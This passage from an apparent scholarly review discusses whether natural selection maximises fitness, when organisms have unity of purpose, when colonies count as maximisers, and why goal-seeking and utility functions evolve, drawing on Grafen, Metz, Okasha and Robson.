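Whether the theorem supports MAX-B depends on whether the predicted rise of 0.25 is the part of the change that selection causes. *The left hand side of the Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* (Grafen 2018) argues that it is. Grafen divides the total change into Fisher's component, a component from the way alleles combine into genotypes, and a component from changes in what each genotype does.

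Grafen argues that the second component is not selection by considering a population in which all genotypes are equally fit. If its members fertilise themselves, the heterozygotes (individuals with two different alleles) halve in number each generation. This can change the average height, for example, without any selection, while Fisher's component stays at zero. The argument is convincing, and it also applies to the all-AS population, whose mean fitness fell from 1 to 0.775 although everyone in the first generation was equally fit.

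For the component that comes from changes in what each genotype does, Grafen argues that these changes happen after selection has acted, and that selection has no foresight. This is less convincing, because a process can cause later harm without foreseeing it. In the prisoner's dilemma, payoffs fall because selection has made defectors more common. Birch objects to Fisher's interpretation on these grounds, and also considers a fallback on which the theorem describes selection "in a constant genic environment". But selection changes this environment whenever it changes the frequencies that the average effects depend on, so the fallback claims only that mean fitness rises unless changes in this environment prevent it.

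### Moran's result and the streetcar reply

Mean fitness rises reliably in models with a single gene, random mating, constant fitnesses and differences only in survival. But in 1964 P. A. P. Moran built a model with two genes in which mean fitness falls and the population settles far from any peak. He concluded that the landscape picture was wrong altogether. According to Birch, later results by Ewens and Samuel Karlin strengthened Moran's case and left both MAX-A and MAX-B "extremely dubious" wherever fitness depends on several genes.

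The difficulty arises because sexual reproduction breaks up combinations of genes, as a simpler case than Moran's shows. Suppose each organism carries one copy of each of two genes, with versions A or a and B or b. The matched pairs AB and ab have a fitness of 1, and the mismatched pairs Ab and aB have a fitness of 0.5. If the population starts with equal numbers of AB and ab, half of all matings are between an AB and an ab. If the genes shuffle freely, half of the offspring of those matings are mismatched, so mean fitness drops from 1 to 0.875 in one generation. Selection favours the matched pairs in every later generation, but mean fitness keeps falling towards about 0.82 as long as AB and ab stay equally common.

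The claim that selection maximises fitness is even harder to defend when an organism's fitness depends on what others do. Birch cites a 1967 result that selection can hold a population at a stable equilibrium where fitness is at a minimum. Researchers have since proposed that populations at such points may split into two groups that evolve in different directions.

The biologist Peter Hammerstein defended MAX-C in 1996 by comparing an evolving population to a streetcar. The streetcar stops temporarily at places that depend on genetic detail, until a mutation gets it moving again. It can stop for good only where no feasible mutant could do better, which is at a Nash equilibrium. On this view, the sickle-cell equilibrium is a temporary stop. Suppose a new allele protected everyone who carried it against malaria and never caused anaemia. Its carriers would have a fitness of 1, compared with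 a population mean of 0.911, so the allele would initially spread at about 10% per generation.

This seems to be the best theoretical defence of MAX-C, but it requires that the right mutations occur and that the environment stay the same for long enough, neither of which can be established by theory alone. Ilan Eshel and Marcus Feldman, who proved related results, pointed out that a population in a newly colonised habitat will probably be near a short-term equilibrium that isn't stable in the long run. Birch adds that the argument gives mutation as large a role as selection, because selection alone often can't overcome the genetic obstacle.

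The streetcar argument also doesn't establish MAX-D, because it describes the last stop without showing that populations reliably get there. Some populations cycle instead. In certain bacteria, a strain that makes a poison displaces a sensitive strain, a resistant strain that makes no poison outgrows the poison-making strain, and the sensitive strain outgrows the resistant one because resistance slows growth. Each strain outcompetes the one it replaces, but the improvements don't accumulate.

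### Grafen's links between genes and choices

The Formal Darwinism project tries to connect gene frequencies directly with individual choice. *A First Formal Link between the Price Equation and an Optimization Program* (Grafen 2002) relates the Price equation, which describes how gene frequencies change, to an optimisation programme, which economists use to describe rational choice. An optimisation programme consists of a set of available options and a quantity to maximise. Here the options are phenotypes, and the quantity is an organism's expected number of offspring relative to the population average.

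Two definitions connect them. There is "scope for selection" if some possible heritable score would be expected to change its average in the next generation. There is "potential for positive selection" if X contains some phenotype that selection would favour if it were present. Grafen then proves four links:

1. If every individual has an optimal phenotype, there is neither scope for selection nor potential for positive selection.
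2. If all individuals fall short of the optimum by the same amount, there is no scope for selection but there is potential for positive selection.
3. If individuals differ in the quantity, there is scope for selection, and the expected change in the frequency of every gene equals its covariance with that quantity.
4. If there is neither scope for selection nor potential for positive selection, every individual has an optimal phenotype.

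The proofs assume that there is no mutation and that every gene has a fair chance of getting into the next generation, which excludes conflict between genes in one body. They also assume that all individuals face the same problem, so that if two of them swapped phenotypes, they would swap expected success too. The 2002 version leaves out social behaviour and any dependence of fitness on what others do. But the links hold for any number of genes, however they interact and wherever they lie on the chromosomes. Grafen takes this generality as evidence that the tendency to optimise is inherent in selection rather than an accident of particular models.

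The links would support MAX-C if a population had neither scope nor potential for selection exactly when it was at a stable equilibrium. Birch shows that neither condition implies the other. The sickle-cell population at q = 1/9 is at a stable equilibrium, but it has both scope and potential, because the definitions count genes that don't exist, such as one for harmless resistance to malaria. The all-AS population has neither scope nor potential, since every member is optimal, but it isn't at a stable equilibrium, because half its members are suboptimal a generation later.

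Grafen had already described a case of the second kind, in which AA and BB individuals are both optimal but their AB offspring are not. He acknowledged that the links don't imply that selection ends with every individual having an optimal phenotype. In defence, he argued that selection produces design through changes in gene frequencies, and that the way genes combine contributes nothing to design.

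Okasha and Paternotte (2014), in *Adaptation, Fitness and the Selection-Optimality Links*, explain why the links between selection and optimality don't help behavioural ecologists very much. When behavioural ecologists assume that animals maximise fitness, they are also assuming that a wide range of phenotypes was available and that genetics didn't stop the best one from taking over. The links would hold even if both of these assumptions were false for every species. Okasha and Paternotte suggest using the links instead as conditions that any good definition of fitness should satisfy.

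Birch later took a more sympathetic view. Grafen, like Hammerstein, can be read as proposing an unusual definition of equilibrium that rules out states where some phenotypes are suboptimal. MAX-C is true on that definition, given the assumptions of the proofs, but the links don't show whether populations tend to reach such equilibria.

Social behaviour makes it harder to say what an individual would be maximising. An animal that helps its sister may have fewer offspring and still spread its genes, because the sister probably shares them. In 2006 Grafen extended the links to such cases by replacing an individual's own fitness with its inclusive fitness, which also counts its effects on relatives, weighted by how closely related they are.

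Lehmann, Alger and Weibull (2015), in *Does evolution lead to maximizing behavior?*, studied populations divided into local groups. They asked whether individuals appear to maximise some goal of their own in states that no mutant can invade. They found no simple goal that works in general, because a gene's success depends on effects spread over many generations. When selection is weak, however, individuals behave as if they were maximising a weighted sum of their own and their neighbours' payoffs.

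### When evolution maximises anything

A more general question is when selection maximises any quantity at all. *When Does Evolution Optimize?* (Metz, Mylius and Diekmann, 1996) begins with a confusion in the literature on life histories. Biologists often state that evolution maximises an individual's expected number of offspring over its lifetime, then add that crowding keeps this number at 1. Both statements can be true, but only for a specified environment. In the environment that the established type has created, that type has an expected one offspring per individual, and every alternative has fewer.

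To make this explicit, they write ρ(X, E) for the long-run growth rate of a small group of type X in environment E. The environment includes everything outside the individual that affects its survival and reproduction, including other members of its species. The established, or "resident", type shapes this environment, and its own growth rate there is zero, since its population neither explodes nor dies out. A mutant can invade if its growth rate is positive. Metz, Mylius and Diekmann (2008), in *When does evolution optimize?*, give the condition under which selection maximises some function of the traits, whatever limits there are on which traits are possible:

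$$\mathrm{sign}\,\rho(X,E)=\mathrm{sign}\big[\psi(X)+\varphi(E)\big]$$

Here ψ(X) is a single number measuring how well a type with traits X copes, and φ(E) is a single number measuring how good the environment E is. A type can grow exactly when ψ(X) + φ(E) > 0. The traits and the environment can be arbitrarily complicated, but each must affect the sign of the growth rate only through its one number. If this holds, selection maximises ψ.

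The condition is necessary as well as sufficient. *Derivation of the "ecological" necessary and sufficient conditions*, which considers only two types at a time, gives a short proof. Suppose that maximising some function ψ predicts the winner whichever types are available. It must then do so when the only types are a resident X₁ and a mutant X₂, so the mutant can grow in the resident's environment exactly when ψ(X₂) is greater than ψ(X₁). Setting φ for that environment equal to −ψ(X₁) gives the condition above.

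When types compete for a single food and differ only in the level of food they need to hold their numbers steady, selection maximises the ability to live on little. A resident population eats the food down to the level it needs, and a mutant that can live on less will invade and eat it down further. Selection therefore also makes the environment as poor as it can. Metz and colleagues prove that whenever selection maximises a property of the organisms, it also minimises some measure of the quality of their environment. They call this a "Verelendungs principle", from the German word for impoverishment. The prisoner's dilemma also fits this pattern if crowding affects all the animals equally. An animal that defects more often can always invade a population that defects less often, so selection maximises the tendency to defect while the animals' social environment gets worse.

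With predators added, fast feeders might strip the food and support many predators, while armoured animals feed slowly, leave more food and support few predators. An armoured mutant may then do well among fast feeders, where armour is worth more than speed, and a fast feeder may do well among armoured animals, where food is plentiful and predators are scarce. If so, each type can invade the other. ψ could predict this only if each type scored higher than the other, which is impossible. The environment now varies in both food and predators, and which type does better depends on how the residents have changed them.

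Most populations affect more than one thing that matters to them, such as food, predators, parasites and nesting sites, so feedback usually breaks the condition. Gyllenberg, Metz and Service (2011) show in *When do optimisation arguments make evolutionary sense?* that a single cycle in which B can invade A, C can invade B and A can invade C is enough to prove that selection isn't maximising anything. Metz and colleagues conclude that a pure optimisation approach works only when the feedback is "of a particularly simple kind". Rohr and Loeuille (2022) review the evidence at larger scales, including whole ecosystems, and also report that evolution rarely optimises.

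### The case for evidence, trait by trait

Despite these results, behavioural ecologists have had considerable success by assuming that animals maximise fitness. Gyllenberg and colleagues have a good explanation. At an evolutionary resting point, the resident type is the best one for the current environment, including the residents' own effects on it. A biologist can therefore predict what the animals do by measuring that environment and working out the best behaviour in it. This method cannot predict the environment itself, and it may fail if people change the environment, for example by fishing more heavily.

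This local kind of maximising may be enough for agency. "It maximises its intake given the food and hawks around it" can be an excellent description of a foraging bird's goal for an observer predicting what it will do in the woods where it lives, even if no quantity has been rising over evolutionary time. But inferring such maximising from selection still requires that the population is near an equilibrium and that genetics has not left most individuals with second-best phenotypes.

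According to Wilson, Okasha wants evidence instead of a general theorem because of requirements like these. To show that killing malformed pups is the best policy for a female rat, for instance, a biologist would need to compare it with feasible alternatives in conditions like those in which it evolved, and check that rats could inherit those alternatives.

Defending the idea, Grafen wrote in 2014 that we should expect something close to fitness maximisation very generally, and that only particular circumstances prevent it. Stuart West and Maxwell Burton-Chellew went further in 2013 and credited behavioural ecology with an "extremely solid theoretical grounding", citing Grafen's results. Both statements imply that exceptions are rare, and this is their weak point. Okasha and Paternotte ask how anyone knows this, given that genes very often interact. They grant that the success of the research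 may well show that serious exceptions are uncommon, but then that success, rather than the theorems, justifies the assumption.

There is also a practical defence. For most traits in most species, nobody knows the genetics in enough detail to model it. Grafen's "phenotypic gambit" is the bet that one can understand how a trait evolved without this knowledge. Birch thinks the bet is a reasonable way to generate hypotheses and has produced many credible ones. But he doesn't think a hypothesis becomes knowledge just because an optimality model fits, since the genetics might have been unfavourable and the fit a matter of luck.

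Birch also suggests that if selection maximises fitness only under special conditions, a trait that comes close to the optimum is evidence that such conditions held in its past. Biologists could then look for independent signs of those conditions, such as a long period in a stable environment or a mating system that kept good combinations of genes together.

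## Which unit ends up with the goal

Even if selection has brought every trait of an animal close to its optimum, the animal might have no goal of its own, because each trait could be optimal for something different. Okasha points out that functions belong to traits, while goals belong to the whole that has those traits. A meerkat's alarm call has the function of warning other meerkats, but when biologists say that something wants to warn them, they mean the meerkat, not the call. Similarly, a person's visual cortex processes information, but the person sees the car coming and steps out of the way.

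To get from a list of functions to a single goal, the organism's fitness, a biologist has to assume that the functions fit together. This condition is called unity of purpose, and Okasha models it on human agency. A person's goals must not conflict too badly, and the person's actions must mostly further them. If someone falls far enough short on either count, nobody can say what they are trying to do. An organism has unity of purpose only if whatever helps the genes behind one trait to spread also helps the genes behind its other traits.

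The condition applies to what Okasha's 2018 book calls type 1 agential thinking, which treats the products of evolution, such as organisms, as agents. Type 2 treats selection as an agent, such as a designer choosing among mutations. Wilson reports that the book defends type 1 and finds that type 2 often leads to confusion. For example, selection acts on chromosomes, cells, organisms and parasites at the same time, and what helps one of them multiply may harm another. Thinking of selection as a single designer can hide these conflicts, because it is easy to assume that such a designer would give each of its products a single purpose.

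### Traits that serve a chromosome, a parasite or a gene

A male fruit fly normally passes his X chromosome to his daughters and his Y to his sons. In *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, some males carry a variant X with genes that disrupt sperm production, so that no sperm carry a Y and the males have no sons. These males also make far fewer viable sperm than normal males. Suppose this reduces a male's offspring from 100 to 80. An ordinary X would be passed to about 50 of the 100, but the variant is passed to all 80. A gene on any chromosome other than the X or Y is passed to about half the offspring in both cases, so its copies drop from 50 to 40. The trait therefore helps the X chromosome reproduce at the expense of most of the fly's other genes. The fly's mating behaviour still serves the whole fly, so treating the fly as a single agent would help explain its courtship, but not why it makes no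 sperm with a Y.

An ant infected with the liver fluke *Dicrocoelium dendriticum* climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps its jaws to the tip, where a sheep is more likely to swallow it. The fluke has to get into a sheep to complete its life cycle, so the climb serves the fluke's reproduction. Most of the ant's other behaviour, such as its foraging, still serves the ant. This conflict is sharper than the one in the fly, because the X chromosome can spread only if the fly has daughters, whereas the fluke gains when a sheep eats the ant.

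The red fire ant has a gene called Gp-9, which comes in two versions. Queens with two copies of one version do not survive. Queens with two copies of the other version are healthy, but workers with one copy of each behead them, probably after recognising them by smell. According to Wilson, this is a "green-beard" effect, in which a gene produces both a trait and the ability to recognise that trait in others. The killings help spread the version that the workers carry and the dead queens lack, but they probably do little for the workers' other genes, which a queen can carry whichever version of Gp-9 she has.

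Wilson asks whether this example requires treating a gene as the agent, since whole ants detect and attack the queens. But we can know which unit performs a behaviour without knowing whose reproduction it serves. A biologist who assumed that the workers were promoting their relatives' reproduction would have no reason to expect them to choose which queens to attack by this one gene.

Okasha also imagines a gene that makes a female mouse kill any of her pups that don't carry it. Suppose five pups in a litter of ten carry the gene and each pup has a 50% chance of surviving. If killing the other five raises the carriers' chances to 70%, the average number of surviving carriers rises from 2.5 to 3.5, but the mother's total falls from 5 surviving pups to 3.5. The behaviour looks like that of the rats that kill malformed pups, and selection explains both, but "she doesn't want to waste resources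 on them" explains only what the rats do.

### Why most bodies hold together

Patten, Schenkel and Ågren (2023), in *Adaptation in the face of internal conflict*, discuss the "paradox of the organism", which is that organisms seem to function as purposeful wholes even though selfish genes and cancer cells can undermine them from within. Much of the explanation is that some mechanisms leave each gene with few ways to spread except by helping the whole organism to reproduce.

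Meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, is the most important of these mechanisms. When it is fair, each of an organism's two copies of a gene has an even chance of getting into any given egg or sperm. A gene can then get more copies into the next generation only by increasing the organism's number of offspring, which helps the organism's other genes just as much. The variant X in the fly spreads by breaking the even-chance rule.

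An animal grows from a single cell, so its cells are genetically identical apart from new mutations. Programmed cell death depends on this. If a damaged cell destroys itself, its genes can still be passed on, because the cells that make eggs or sperm carry them too. A gene that makes damaged cells die can therefore spread by keeping the rest of the body alive. A mutant cell that escapes this control may multiply as a tumour, but its descendants usually die with the body.

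Mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, have their own genes. When two cells fuse during sex, two sets of mitochondria can end up competing inside one cell. Ågren and Patten (2022), in *Genetic conflicts and the case for licensed anthropomorphizing*, describe a model by Laurence Hurst and W. D. Hamilton in which a gene in the cell nucleus destroys the mitochondria from its own cell at mating. This gene can spread if it is linked to another that makes its carriers mate only with the opposite type. Hurst and Hamilton argued that separate sexes evolved in this way, and found them only in organisms whose cells fuse during sex, not in those that only exchange nuclei. But inheritance from one parent creates a different conflict, because mitochondrial genes that pass only through the mother gain nothing from pollen. In some flowering plants, these genes make the plant male-sterile.

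Selection can also favour genes that silence selfish ones. The biologist Egbert Leigh argued that an organism's genes form a "parliament" with a shared interest in suppressing any gene that harms the organism, and that they usually succeed because there are so many of them. Scott and West (2019), in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*, tested this with a model of a "distorter", a gene that changes some trait for the worse but is passed to more than half of its carrier's offspring.

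Under the paper's illustrative formulas, a fairly strong distorter gets into 67% of its carrier's offspring and reduces their number by 23%. An ordinary gene would have reached 50 offspring out of 100, while the distorter reaches 52 out of 77, so it spreads. A gene elsewhere in the genome reaches only half of the 77, about 39. Suppose a new version of that gene silences the distorter but reduces the number of offspring by 15%. It reaches half of 85, about 43, so it spreads too, and the distorter loses its advantage and disappears.

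In general, a suppressor spreads when it does less harm than it prevents. In this example, a weak distorter that gets into 59% of offspring and reduces their number by 8% would survive, because silencing it would reduce their number by 15%. It would spread until every individual carried it. They would all then have 8% fewer offspring, and the distorter would no longer gain anything. Scott and West expect real suppressors to do little harm, which would leave only very weak distorters. They also find that selection tends to make distorters stronger and so more likely to be suppressed.

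This part of the model assumes that a suitable suppressor is likely to arise by mutation. Scott and West relaxed that assumption in simulations where distorters and suppressors kept arising across the genome, and the majority of genes still generally prevailed. But biologists have found many sex-ratio distorters in nature, including the one in *D. pseudoobscura*, so the majority has not always prevailed. The results make it reasonable to start by treating an organism as a single agent, but a biologist still has to check for exceptions.

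### When a colony counts as a maximiser

Groups of organisms compete too, but selection between groups isn't enough to give a group a goal. Take the prisoner's dilemma again, with half the animals cooperating, and treat each pair that meets as a group. Two cooperators have an average of 3 offspring each, a mixed pair 2.5 and two defectors 1, so pairs with more cooperators do better. But within a mixed pair, all the offspring are the defector's. *Capturing the superorganism* (Gardner and Grafen, 2009) uses a form of the Price equation that separates these two effects:

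$$\mathrm{Cov}(w_{ij},p_{ij})=\mathrm{Cov}(w_i,p_i)+\mathrm{E}\big[\mathrm{Cov}_j(w_{ij},p_{ij})\big]$$

Here w_ij is the number of offspring of individual j in group i, p_ij is its trait value, and w_i and p_i are the averages for group i. The between-group selection term is +0.25 and the within-group term is −0.625. They add up to −0.375, the covariance found earlier for the whole population. Selection between pairs favours cooperation, but selection within pairs opposes it more strongly.

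Gardner and Grafen treat a group as a maximiser only if the links between selection and optimality that Grafen had proved for individuals also hold for the group, with the group's expected reproductive success as the quantity to maximise. They count six such links.

All six links hold if the members of each group are genetically identical. In the example, every pair would then consist of two cooperators or two defectors. Cooperators would have 3 offspring each and defectors 1, so cooperators would rise from half the population to three quarters in one generation.

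If group members differ genetically but something ensures that they all expect the same number of offspring, only four of the links hold. Suppose mixed pairs had to share their reproduction equally, with 2.5 offspring each. Cooperators would then average 2.75 offspring and defectors 1.75, so cooperation would still spread. But some improvements to a group might require several members to carry the same new gene. While the gene is rare, its carriers seldom share a group, so the improvement may never begin to spread and the groups stay worse than they could be.

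When group members differ genetically and can also compete, none of the six links holds in general. Gardner and Grafen accept that no real species is completely free of selection within groups, but reply that the case for individual organisms also rests on idealisations, such as perfectly fair meiosis, and has still been very successful. They think group adaptation is a useful idea where competition within the group has a negligible effect, and they say this is clearly not true of most species.

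Honeybee colonies come close to suppressing internal competition because workers eat one another's eggs. Gardner and Grafen argue that this "policing" is a cause of group adaptation rather than an example of it, since a colony can't count as a maximiser, pursuing a goal of its own, until that competition has been suppressed. Policing therefore needs another explanation, and kinship provides one. The queen mates with many males, so most of the workers are half-sisters, and a worker is twice as closely related to the queen's sons as to a half-sister's sons.

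Gardner and Grafen argue that a sterile worker caste is neither necessary nor sufficient for a colony to be a "superorganism", an individual in its own right, although many biologists treat sterility as the mark of one. A group of clones can have adaptations of its own without any sterile members. Sterile workers may still be in conflict with their queen over how many sons and daughters the colony raises.

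Twyman and Gardner (2026), in *A formal theory of group-level adaptation for obligate eusociality*, extend the theory to colonies with one reproducing queen and sterile workers. All six links hold, whether the queen's genes, the workers' genes or both determine the colony's traits. But the queen and workers must share some genes, or improvements from the workers' genes cannot reach the next generation. Biologists have described such colonies only in some stingless bees and ants. In many other species, workers can lay male eggs or several queens reproduce, and then all six links fail. The model also has no separate sexes, so it leaves out the conflict over sons and daughters.

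Twyman and Gardner model new genetic variants as arriving in whole groups, as if a fully formed colony had migrated from elsewhere. They suggest this could restore the missing links for groups whose members differ genetically but expect equal reproduction. It may well do so, but the animals would be the same, so whether some groups count as full maximisers depends partly on how the theorist introduces mutants.

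### Unity as a matter of degree

If unity of purpose has to be complete, hardly any organism has it, because selfish genes survive in so many species. Wilson argues that the condition loses much of its force once it allows exceptions. Without a limit on how much disunity is allowed, a biologist can't use it to decide when to stop treating the organism as the agent and turn to its genes. One could describe a male-sterile plant as an agent that tolerates its mitochondria, much as people remain agents despite a good deal of inner conflict. Okasha, writing four years after the book that Wilson reviewed, requires only the absence of genetic conflict "or nearly enough", which concedes that unity comes in degrees.

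Wilson seems right that the condition can't set a threshold for agency. Unity of purpose also isn't sufficient for agency. A gene trivially has it if its only purpose is to outcompete its rivals, yet genes don't show goal-directed behaviour or flexibility.

We can still estimate how useful a goal description is by counting the goals it needs. One goal covers nearly everything a healthy ant does, but describing an infected ant takes two. Each additional goal makes the description longer, and if every trait needed its own goal, the description would be no shorter than a list of functions. Counting goals lets us compare organisms without drawing a line between agents and everything else.

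The condition also helps predict where a goal description will fail, because conflicts arise over particular traits. Most of an animal's genes gain equally when it finds food or escapes a predator, but they may not gain equally from how it grows in the womb. In mammals and seed plants, a few hundred genes are more active when inherited from one particular parent. David Haig explained this by noting that a mother's later young may have different fathers. Genes that a foetus inherits from its mother therefore do better if the foetus leaves more of her resources for her later young, while genes from its father lose little or nothing if it takes more. Ågren and Patten report that the evidence largely fits Haig's theory. A biologist can therefore treat a mouse as a single agent when studying how it forages, but as two parties with different interests when studying how it grew before birth.

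## When goal-seeking control beats fixed responses

Unity of purpose, in which all of an organism's traits serve one goal, doesn't explain why some organisms change what they do to reach a goal. A cactus can have as much unity of purpose as a mouse, but its spines do the same thing throughout its life. Adjusting to circumstances takes energy, time, and sense organs or signalling molecules, and selection favours it only where it adds more to fitness than these requirements take away.

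### What a cue is worth

Suppose a bird looks for insects each morning either under bark or among leaves, and the insects are under bark with probability p. A bird with a fixed response always searches the likelier place and succeeds with probability max(p, 1 − p). Another bird follows a cue, such as the dampness of the air, which leads it to the right place with probability q wherever the insects are. Sensing and using the cue costs c, and a success is worth b. The bird that follows the cue does better if

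$$b\,[\,q-\max(p,1-p)\,]>c$$

With b = 10, q = 0.9 and c = 2, this bird's net gain is 7 for any value of p. The fixed response yields 6 if p = 0.6 and 8 if p = 0.8, so flexibility is better only in the first case. The two do equally well when the insects are in the likelier place 70% of the time.

A variable environment alone therefore doesn't make flexibility better than a fixed response. At this cost, a cue that is right 70% of the time can at best match a fixed response, and only if the insects are equally likely to be in either place. At p = 0.6, even the 90% cue isn't worth following if a success is worth less than about 6.7.

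The biologists Aimee Dunlap and David Stephens tested a similar model on fruit flies in 2009. Over 30 generations, they varied how predictable the best action was, which corresponds to max(p, 1 − p), and how reliable a fly's own experience was as a guide, which corresponds to q. Some patterns of change favoured learning, and others selected against it.

The model uses averages, which is fair when birds in different trees face different conditions. But when a whole population faces the same conditions, one wrong guess can end a lineage. *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior* (Robson, 2001) recounts an example of animals whose fur either turns white or stays dark each autumn, before a winter that is equally likely to be snowy or clear. In the extreme case, where every animal with the wrong colour dies, a type that always turns white and a type that always stays dark both eventually die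 out. A type whose members each turn white with a probability of one half keeps about half its members every winter.

In another of Robson's examples, squirrels can gather enough nuts for a short winter, with a 3/4 chance of surviving the gathering, or enough for a long winter, with a 1/2 chance. If one winter in a hundred is long, the type whose population grows fastest over many generations prepares for a long winter with a probability of 3%. These squirrels don't sense what is coming or adjust to it. When animals have no usable cues about what is coming, selection can favour a random mixture of fixed responses, without goal-seeking.

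### Why a goal can be cheaper than a list

Godfrey-Smith (2012), in *Naturalism and teleology*, proposes a much more general link between flexibility and surroundings. The "environmental complexity thesis" holds that the function of cognition is to enable an agent to deal with environmental complexity, roughly the variety of conditions that matter to it. Lyon, in *Environmental complexity, adaptability and bacterial cognition*, finds support for the thesis in bacteria. Microbiologists already treat a large number of signalling proteins in a bacterium's genome as a sign of complex surroundings, although Lyon warns that the number is not always a reliable guide to the complexity of the bacterium's behaviour.

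Keijzer and Arnellos (2017), in *The animal sensorimotor organization*, doubt that the thesis explains how animal bodies arose. They think the complexity that mattered in the first animals may have been inside the body, where many cells had to contract together before the animal could move around. A nervous system that evolved to coordinate muscles could later have become useful for pursuing goals.

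The thesis also covers more than goal-seeking. Seth defends a variant that distinguishes complex behaviour from complex mechanisms. The bird with the cue, for example, might search under bark by reflex whenever the air is damp, and a very short device description would then cover it. But the list of reflexes grows with the number of situations, and at some point a goal becomes simpler than the list.

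Robson shows this with an individual that meets N foods two at a time and must pick the one better for its fitness. Storing the right choice for every pair takes N(N − 1)/2 entries, while storing a value for each food takes only N entries, plus some machinery for comparing values. If each entry uses one unit of resources and the machinery uses 50, a list of choices for ten foods uses 45 units and values use 60. For twenty foods, the list uses 190 and values use 70. The saving is possible only because the foods have a consistent ranking. If food A were better than B, B better than C, and C better than A, no set of values could replace the list.

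The philosopher Armin Schulz develops a similar argument in *Efficient Cognition* (2018). An animal that works out what to do from a represented goal does not need a long list of separate connections between perceptions and actions, so it has less to change when conditions change. But it decides more slowly and needs more attention. On this account, goals should be rare where decisions are urgent or situations are few. The knee reflex and the clam seem to fit this prediction.

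Kim Sterelny's *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003) attributes much of the pressure to other animals. Prey hide and rivals give false signals, which makes any single cue less reliable (a lower q in the model). An animal may then do better if it combines several cues and can use the result for many different actions. This is an argument for representing the world, but Sterelny treats wants separately. Hunger and thirst can steer an animal with few needs, because its body triggers them and it doesn't have to represent an outcome. Stored preferences become more useful when an animal has many possible actions, or needs that its body doesn't signal.

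Tomasello, in *The Evolution of Agency*, also starts from the fact that no organism can be prepared for every contingency. He describes an alternative, feedback control, in which an organism pursues a goal, decides how best to reach it in the current situation, and monitors whether its action is working. He thinks four types of agency appeared in turn among the ancestors of humans. On his account, early vertebrates were goal-directed agents, early mammals were intentional ones and early apes were rational ones, while early humans could also act as agents together.

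Robson's count of entries leaves out a benefit of monitoring. A list of fixed responses can fail when an action goes wrong in a way it doesn't cover, while a feedback controller needs only to detect that it hasn't reached the goal. But a thermostat has this benefit too, so the benefit supports goal-seeking behaviour more directly than it supports planning.

### Robson's case for built-in wants

The economist Arthur Robson argues that selection can settle only some parts of a decision in advance. *Biology and the Arguments of Utility* (Rayo and Robson, 2012) illustrates this with food. Food consistently helped an animal's ancestors reproduce, so selection can build in a desire for it, but only the individual animal can find out where the food is this week.

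Robson compares this to a firm whose owner sets a manager's incentives and leaves the daily decisions to the manager. The comparison treats selection as a designer, but the argument holds without one. If food moves around faster than gene frequencies can change, a lineage that has a fixed desire for food but can change where it searches will outgrow one that always searches the same places.

Robson (2001), in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, makes the argument precise with a "two-armed bandit", a gambling machine with two levers whose payoffs the player doesn't know. Each pull gives some rate of food consumption, which in turn gives some rate of producing offspring. Vromen, in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, describes the rule that Robson's individuals follow:

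1. Alternate between the levers and keep a running total of how much more utility one has given than the other.
2. When the difference passes a set value, choose the lever that is ahead from then on.

If utility equals the rate of producing offspring and the individual pulls the levers very many times, this rule leads to the evolutionary optimum whatever the payoffs are, without requiring any beliefs about probabilities. But the form of the utility function matters. Suppose offspring arrive at a rate equal to the square root of the food eaten. A lever that always gives 2 units of food then yields a rate of 1.41, while one that gives 0 or 5 units with equal probability yields an average of 1.12. An individual whose utility was the amount of food would choose the second lever, because it gives 2.5 units on average, and would have fewer offspring.

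Robson also proves a converse, that any rule that is optimal for every possible pair of levers must have this utility function implicit in its choices. The proof is only about choices, so it shows that the individual acts as if it maximises utility but leaves open whether anything inside it represents utility. A separate reason to expect an internal representation is that storing values takes fewer resources than storing a list, though this saving depends on the resources needed to build a brain.

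Vromen objects that although the rule is simple to compute, keeping an accurate running total could take more memory than early animals had. A less demanding rule is to stay with a lever if the last result was satisfying and switch if it wasn't, but an individual following it may go on switching forever. Vromen concludes that Robson has explained the advantage of sophisticated reasoning but taken the utility function for granted. He also objects that Robson offers no evidence that our ancestors faced such gambles, or that they competed against the automata in his models, whose choices are entirely innate.

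Some animals seem able to cope with the memory problem. Robson cites a 1978 experiment in which great tits chose between two sources of food with unknown chances of success. The birds gave up some food early to gain information, and came within 5% of the best possible total. The objection about rivals is harder to meet. Some animals could have used a set of specialised rules of thumb, and showing that a general maximiser beats rigid automata doesn't show that it would beat these animals too.

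### Why the goal is usually a stand-in

Selection favours reproduction, but animals want food and sex instead of offspring. Robson's explanation is that an individual has too few offspring to learn from. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, give an example in which option A produces two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3, and option B reverses these probabilities. An individual tries each once, commits to the one that produced more, and chooses at random if they tie. It ends up with the worse option, B, a third of the time.

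An individual with an inborn preference for A has an average of 5/3, or about 1.67, offspring. One that experiments has about 1.56, allowing for mistakes but not counting the trials. The difference is only 7%, but if the two types start out equally common, the type with the inborn preference will be twice as common as the other after ten generations. In effect, the preference reflects the experience of many ancestors. *Fitness maximizers employ pessimistic probability weighting for decisions under risk* adds that fitness plays out over longer than an individual's lifespan, so organisms rely on more immediate signals that give feedback in time to be useful.

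A stand-in for reproductive success may be a cause of it, like food, or only something that varies with a cause, like the light that plankton track. Wright thought that a behaviour's goal could differ from its function in both cases. Okasha disagrees about food. If eating leads to offspring, it contributes to fitness, and biologists can equally well call it the function of foraging. Keeping the light constant, however, helps plankton only as long as light remains a good guide to whatever does affect their fitness, probably predators.

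A stand-in that only correlates with what an organism needs can fail completely. Hatchling sea turtles crawl towards the brightest part of the horizon. This is usually the sea on a natural beach, but may be a hotel on a developed one. A stand-in that helps provide what the organism needs tends to fail through excess. Sugar still supplies energy, but people who can have as much as they like gain nothing from most of it. John Tooby and Leda Cosmides argued more generally in 1992 that organisms execute adaptations and do not maximise fitness. Past selection built mechanisms that keep operating when conditions change. Machine training can produce a similar mismatch between what is rewarded and what a system pursues.

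The nervous system also limits how finely stand-ins can distinguish between options. Robson imagines an individual that chooses between two options, experiences each as either "high" or "low", and guesses when both feel the same. If the dividing line is at the median of the options it usually meets, the individual chooses wrongly a quarter of the time. If only the top tenth of options feel "high", it chooses wrongly 41% of the time. The best dividing line therefore changes when the surroundings change.

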